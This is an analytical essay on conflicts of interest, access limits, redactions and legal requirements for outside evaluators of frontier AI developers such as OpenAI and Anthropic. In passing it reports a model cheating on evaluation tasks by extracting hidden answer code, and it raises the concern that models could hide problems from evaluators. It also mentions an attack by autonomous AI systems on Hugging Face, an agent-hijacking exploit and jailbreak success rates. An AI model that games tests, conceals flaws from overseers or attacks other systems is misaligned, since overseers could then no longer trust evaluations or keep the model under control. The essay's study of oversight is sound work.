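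Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used for persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. The conflict seems fairly mild because the two projects covered different risks, but a one-sentence disclosure in the report would have let readers judge that for themselves.

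**Competitors' stakes.** OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman points out that clause 2.2 would allow a developer to control a company that evaluates its rival. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

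Goodfire and Anthropic are also linked through Menlo Ventures, which led that round of investment in Goodfire and is a large investor in Anthropic. If Goodfire's investors would like OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, to look bad, Goodfire's favourable findings about OpenAI become more credible and its unfavourable ones less so.

Doctors who write American heart guidelines follow a stricter rule. A tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. Members with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

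**Family ties.** Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in the developer to his sister, and argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch this. In a real case, METR helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

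A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. But board appointments usually take time to arrange, so under a strict policy, the date the discussions began would also matter.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem and that accountants' rules would probably force METR to stand aside. An accounting firm can usually replace a conflicted auditor with a colleague who has never met the client, but METR may have nobody like that.

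**Donors' holdings.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Gyges traces one such link between METR and Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR later separated. More recently, METR received $10 million through a Coefficient-funded programme at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

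Some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which removes most of their personal gain. Bak-Coleman anticipates this defense. But the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic's value rises, and its grantees can hope for larger grants. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes the same loop for employees who get rich from their AI companies and whose donations then help fund the groups that evaluate those companies.

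The donor's interest seems weaker than that of an evaluator with a job offer. An individual METR researcher would gain very little personally if a good report raised Anthropic's value, and much of this philanthropy exists because the donors fear AI. Still, an evaluator could disclose its major donors' stakes in a footnote.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published his criticisms of the standard within a week. They could fairly reply that clause 2.4 already covers all his examples, since it asks for any relevant conflict. But people filling in a form tend to answer only what it specifically asks, and METR's report on OpenAI shows how a recent job can go unmentioned.

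### Can a small field avoid these ties?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. The second claim is hard to dispute, because someone who has trained a large model knows which results look suspicious, where a developer might cut corners and what to ask for. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's survey partly because its staff understand how such research works.

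The field's small size is a weaker excuse. It explains why evaluators know people at the companies, but not why a checklist would cover only current jobs. Disclosing a past job takes almost no effort and doesn't reduce the number of people available. Recusal is harder, but even a small organisation can usually move one person to a different project for a few weeks.

The small field of outside evaluators could also grow. Booz Allen, a technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients, and firms like it could train evaluators who have never worked for a frontier developer. These firms would have their own ties to developers, since contractors often resell the developers' products or hope to.

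According to Bak-Coleman and the Forum's list of signatories, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These overlapping roles make METR and Transluce less independent of each other than they appear, though this isn't the usual kind of conflict because none of the three organizations is a developer.

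### The charge of ideological closeness

Many evaluators also have links to the effective altruism movement. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies, and critics have attacked METR staff over ties to both the companies and the movement. Bak-Coleman describes a network in which people move between AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy, worked at the effective altruist funder Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum.

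Critics disagree about which way these evaluators are biased. Political opponents expect them to exaggerate danger. But *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from within the AI safety community, argues that Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute have ended up helping the companies they evaluate. One reader replied that the essay overstates its case, but agreed that evaluators like their work partly because it avoids conflict, and that honest findings could still make people complacent.

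Sincere beliefs can distort an assessment even when no money is involved, as the growth forecasts of Republican and Democratic economists suggest. But METR doesn't publish only alarming findings. It twice agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, and its 2025 trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

Ideology may have more influence on which questions evaluators ask. People who worry about losing control of AI will tend to test for scheming and automated research, and may leave out discrimination or harm to children. Each test could be fair while the whole set gave a lopsided picture, just as a drug company can run a sound trial of a question chosen to suit it. The Forum's letter asks developers to embed several evaluators with different views and expertise, which should help. Its signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of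 predictions of AI catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, best known for her work on racial and gender bias. So people well outside effective altruism want independent evaluators, though few evaluators come from outside it yet.

### Government institutes depend on politicians

Government institutes need the support of ministers, though they don't need developers' fees or philanthropists' grants. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

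The government set up the institute without a law like the one that protects the OBR, so ministers could change its priorities without asking Parliament. That doesn't mean they have interfered with any test, but an official who wanted to publish an awkward finding about a favoured investor would have less protection than the head of the OBR.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made it the industry's main point of contact in government, and told it to assess foreign AI systems as well. That September the centre reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were less capable than leading American ones and much easier to hijack. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited the president's AI plan for the evaluation. The measurements may well be right, but the administration wanted American AI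 to come out ahead. Readers therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious about the comparison, as they would be about an affiliated analyst's "buy" rating, until someone without that interest repeats it.

Government institutes also depend on developers to some extent, as private evaluators do. Politico reported in April 2024 that several developers still hadn't given the UK institute access to their models before release, months after leading companies had agreed to such testing at a summit in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary access agreements with the US institute that August. An institute that embarrasses a developer may get less access to its next model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* applies this point to the whole field, which relies on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies.

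Scale AI, the US institute's first outside evaluator, combined voluntary testing with commercial ties to developers. Under an agreement between Scale and the institute in early 2025, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute, which allowed selective reporting. Scale already had a reason to keep developers happy, because its main business was selling them training data. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive.

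The White House still prefers to let the industry police itself. One official told Curi that companies worried about their models were free to slow down, adding, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' voluntary steps but told her he didn't think goodwill was enough.

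## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's goodwill to get access, and usually to publish. Without asking for a favourable finding, the developer can limit the evaluator to a narrow question, withhold the evidence that matters most, or invite someone else next time.

Suppose two of a developer's ten training runs produced models that hide their mistakes. An evaluator that examines one run at random has a 20% chance of picking one of those two. If the developer chooses the run and suspects which two are bad, that chance could fall to zero, and the evaluator's report on the run would still be accurate. Britain's OBR has a legal right to the data it reasonably needs, while an AI evaluator mostly has only the access it could negotiate.

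The effect of an evaluator wanting to be invited back is harder to observe. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This doesn't show that METR held anything back, but readers couldn't tell if it had.

### Testing shortly before release

OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In June 2026 METR reported on one such test, of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire.

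METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
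|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded from these that the model wasn't significantly ahead of others at software and research, and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

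OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that they would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish the opposite conclusion if the private scores had supported it. METR explained this in a footnote and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

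METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's bad behaviour, since it would then probably catch something worse. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might have learned to hide them. To tell whether it had, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in this kind of test.

Anthropic's terms were similar until recently. METR drafted the summary of its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers changed only minor points after its feedback. A veto can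 matter even if the developer never uses it, because evaluators may leave out sentences they expect the developer to remove.

Evaluators can avoid the rush before a launch by assessing a company at regular intervals. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models but decided which non-public information it could disclose.

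### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much more access to a developer when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results.

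Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance, so it depended on Anthropic for their scores, as it had on OpenAI for some of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

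The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for different assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

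Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. By that guess, if Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

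In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run, and may run many more experiments that fail.

### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more out of the same computing power), and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

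Readers can examine the trend in the index, including points for internal models, and argue about which analysis to prefer. But they can't determine from this alone whether the pace of progress has doubled, because the alternative analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's central estimate also rests on evidence it couldn't publish.

The claim that AI caused the acceleration is even harder to check because METR's reasons for believing it are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the full version. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether research could speed up further.

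Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a respectable reason, because anyone worried about rapid AI progress should be wary of publishing details that could speed it up. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have hidden the main finding, since Cotra reports that in the same week it told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

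But the same argument could justify redacting almost any evidence about how fast a company is progressing, including evidence that would embarrass it. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Accountants largely agree on how to check an invoice, so people can rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers seldom make claims clear enough to verify or refute. If evaluators also keep their evidence private, other researchers can't find their mistakes or work out better methods.

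Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but that division matters to anyone judging its claim to put safety first.

### What the companies promised in September

In the summer of 2026, details of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems alarmed the AI field. That September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker, because a company could arguably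 meet it by hiring someone to run one benchmark.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers usually give software companies such time because attackers read their reports too. Such a delay makes less sense for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a weak argument in a risk report.

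Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive material.

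This arrangement began only two weeks before METR's study of research at Anthropic ended, so that study is a poor guide to what the new access will reveal. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has some stake in this, since it was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Their first assessments focus on how OpenAI keeps models aligned and monitored during training and internal use. That focus leaves out many other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

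| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
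| METR | Did existing tests miss bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's internal alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One report, limited to released models |

OpenAI chose the run that METR will examine, but the criterion, "the largest", is hard to manipulate, and it makes sense to look for problems in a large run. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

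The assessments vary widely in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, roughly four times what METR put into its study at Anthropic. Transluce's staff have six weeks for their assessment, starting in early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

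Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR generally refuses payment from AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might still want to buy it.

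**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally bar people for a set time from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. The METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A long enough cooling-off period would have ruled out the job.

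Transluce's embedded staff also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. Security screening is reasonable for anyone working with unreleased models. But a company shouldn't normally decide which assessors are too biased to assess it, since it has little reason to object to those biased in its favour.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

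Having OpenAI confirm testimony protects readers from rumors and honest mistakes. It also gives the company some control over statements that might embarrass it, although refusing to confirm them would make readers suspicious.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This rule may be hard to apply, since nearly all unfavourable evidence about an unreleased system is also confidential. Transluce controls its own report except for redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The ban is a serious restriction because the programme is partly about internal use, and companies often use their strongest models internally long before releasing them.

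OpenAI's board will see more than the public does. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. So someone other than the managers being assessed will know what was redacted.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers think the assessors didn't get enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read the company's internal Slack, where they might see what employees tell one another. She thinks talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots.

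Her point about blind spots seems right even if OpenAI is acting in good faith, because an evaluator can ask for a document only if it knows or suspects that the document exists. An evaluator may learn more from an employee who mentions a failed test in conversation than from another thousand transcripts.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

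The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but the pilot doesn't give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is voluntarily running the pilot with credible partners, but thinks it falls short of Altman's commitment. He finds it telling that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its promises under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger commitment.

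The pilot still looks like progress compared with earlier evaluations. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval. In the pilot, Apollo will have months to work, access to training records and an agreed right to report unfavourable findings.

### The dismissed researchers

By early October, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, accusing them of sharing confidential information. The three have since said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

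After OpenAI announced the pilot, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access and weren't just hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule and still be right about the company's intentions. The statements don't show whether OpenAI would have treated employees who didn't work on safety differently for the same conduct. Losing his job gives Korbak a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its own terms supports his narrower claim about access.

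Whatever the reason for the firings, they may make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators. If an engineer who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the engineer can expect OpenAI to find out, probably before Apollo has learned anything useful. A company that wanted candid conversations could promise in writing not to punish employees for answering evaluators' questions.

### Meta-transparency

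Apollo considers "meta-transparency" rights very important because they let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. METR had similar rights at Anthropic, where it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will describe its conditions using AEF-1, the Forum's standard.

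An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator has found damaging private evidence. The developer redacts something in 90% of such cases, and in 40% of cases where the evidence is harmless, to protect trade secrets. If the evaluator isn't allowed to mention redactions, the reader can't tell a redacted report from a complete one and stays at 30%. If the evaluator is allowed to mention them, a notice of redactions raises the reader's estimate to 49%, while a statement that the developer removed nothing lowers it to about 7%.

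So a developer with nothing to hide has a reason to let evaluators speak and to redact less. But if developers redact every report, the notice carries no information and the reader's estimate returns to 30%. The evaluator can help by describing what type of evidence is missing and how much its conclusion depends on that evidence, as METR did with its table.

Meta-transparency can't replace the evidence itself. Readers know that Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, for example, but not how much of that power goes to safety work.

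### The Forum's five conditions

The open letter on embedded evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September came between the promises and the first agreements. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for five minimum conditions:

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff |
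| Several evaluators with different views and expertise | SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic | Four evaluators, with a shared focus on alignment and safeguards |
| Public findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions for a few critical reasons | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation | METR thought its criticism could affect future access | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
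| Access like that of senior staff who assess the same risks | Roughly granted from 15 October | Not granted |

Anthropic comes closer to the signatories' proposal on access, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a clearer route for complaints. Both companies fall well short on redactions, which the signatories would allow only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. "Non-public" is a far broader category, covering nearly everything an embedded evaluator was brought in to see. A time limit would also help address Anthropic's argument about competitors, because a valuable research trick may be common knowledge a year later.

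Some conditions would probably be easy to meet. For example, a company could promise not to sue an evaluator over an honest finding, which wouldn't require revealing any secrets. Secure funding, which the letter also asks for, wouldn't protect an evaluator completely, because a company can decline to invite it back even if it accepts no fee. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report on OpenAI while negotiating access for the second.

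## What follows when an outside evaluator finds a problem?

When an outside evaluator finds a problem, the public usually sees no response. Developers seldom have to respond to a damaging finding, even one they have allowed an evaluator to publish. A study from November 2026 found that companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to only about one in seven serious findings. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but no American law yet seems to require a developer to fix a problem because an outside evaluator found it.

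### How often companies respond

The figure comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors wrote for the Harvard research centre. They went through 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then sorted the findings in these reports:

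| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 25 (14.0%) |
| Of those 179, findings without one | 154 (86.0%) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it was empirical and concerned something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Developers have little basis for objecting to a standard drawn from their own frameworks, but it probably leaves out harms that those frameworks seldom cover, such as discrimination.

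It also had to concern an identifiable model or developer, which excludes some worrying results. In May 2024, for example, the UK institute reported that every model whose safeguards it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The institute referred to the models only by colours, so no company had to account for its own model's results.

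A company response meant a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly link it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate, which takes judgement. For example, a filter that blocks an evaluator's exact prompt is specific, but it is a weak response if a reworded prompt still works.

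This definition must miss some fixes. A company may repair a weakness quietly because an announcement would show attackers where to look, or because its lawyers don't want to admit a fault. Its next model may also resist the attack without anyone mentioning the evaluator who discovered it. The researchers had good reason to require explicit attribution, since they might otherwise have credited evaluators with improvements that would have happened anyway. But this requirement makes 14% more like a minimum than an estimate of how often companies act.

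The less often companies publicly credit outsiders for the fixes they make, the further the true rate is above that minimum. If they credit outsiders for half of those fixes, they responded to about 28% of the serious findings, and if they do so for a quarter, about 56%. Nobody outside the companies knows this share, so the study can't show whether they ignore most serious findings or act on them without saying so publicly.

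The sample may also be unrepresentative. If an evaluator reports a problem privately and the developer fixes it before release, the finding may never be published, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. But some contracts also keep adverse findings private, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause can let a developer block them, so the public learns only that a review took place. Such clauses aren't universal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR publish its Frontier Risk Report without their approval.

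Policymakers didn't often act either. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action. Without the threat of government action, companies may have little reason to respond. In Gujarat, accurate pollution reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to punish them.

The researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent.

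### One finding that led to a fix and one that apparently didn't

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI wrote that September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. OpenAI described a specific repair and credited the evaluator, which is the kind of response the study looked for.

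That same month, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have announced any change in response. It may have made one without announcing it, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a fix wouldn't reach the copies people already had.

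The two cases differ in more than the companies' willingness to cooperate. OpenAI had invited the test and had a well-defined flaw that its engineers could repair. DeepSeek got a public report from a rival country's government about a general weakness that no developer has fully fixed. A low response rate could therefore partly reflect how hard the problems are.

An announced fix also needs checking. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the company document what it changed and why, and send this to both the verifier and the public body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix hadn't caused related problems. This goes further than the comply-or-explain rules for fiscal forecasters, which don't usually provide for anyone to test a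 government's explanation.

Retesting after a fix can take more work than finding the flaw. An evaluator who tries an attack that works half the time will soon see it succeed. If the attack fails 20 times in a row after the fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%. Even then, the evaluator would have tested only that attack, and a determined attacker would try others.

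### What the laws require

Of the three American states with comprehensive laws on frontier AI, only Illinois requires an outside audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for outside evaluation, but companies choose whether to sign it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not required | Not required | Evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions |
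| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| Who pays | In practice, the developer | In practice, the developer | In practice, the developer | In practice, the developer |
| What independence means | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | No test for evaluators | No test for evaluators | External and adequately qualified |
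| What the public sees | A summary of the audit | How far outside evaluators took part | How far outside evaluators took part | A summary of the developer's risk report, where necessary |
| What an adverse finding triggers | Recommendations and possible penalties | No automatic duty to act | No automatic duty to act | The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable |

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

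Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the independence rule, which bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. This presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, or no developer could pay an auditor. The rule should exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether it excludes one with a large commercial partnership, like Accenture's with Anthropic. The developer still pays its own auditor, as in other issuer-pays arrangements, so it could interview several qualified auditors and hire the most accommodating.

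The auditor seems to have better access than most evaluators have negotiated. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it publishes under the law. The developer can still impose security and confidentiality rules.

The audit's scope is less impressive. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes the act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run one test before each release to see whether the model can help with biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test every time without assessing whether the test was any good. An outside evaluator like METR tries to judge whether the model is dangerous, which is probably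 more useful to know.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied and include recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary. According to a summary sheet from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the developer must also publish a redacted version of the report and send the material to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

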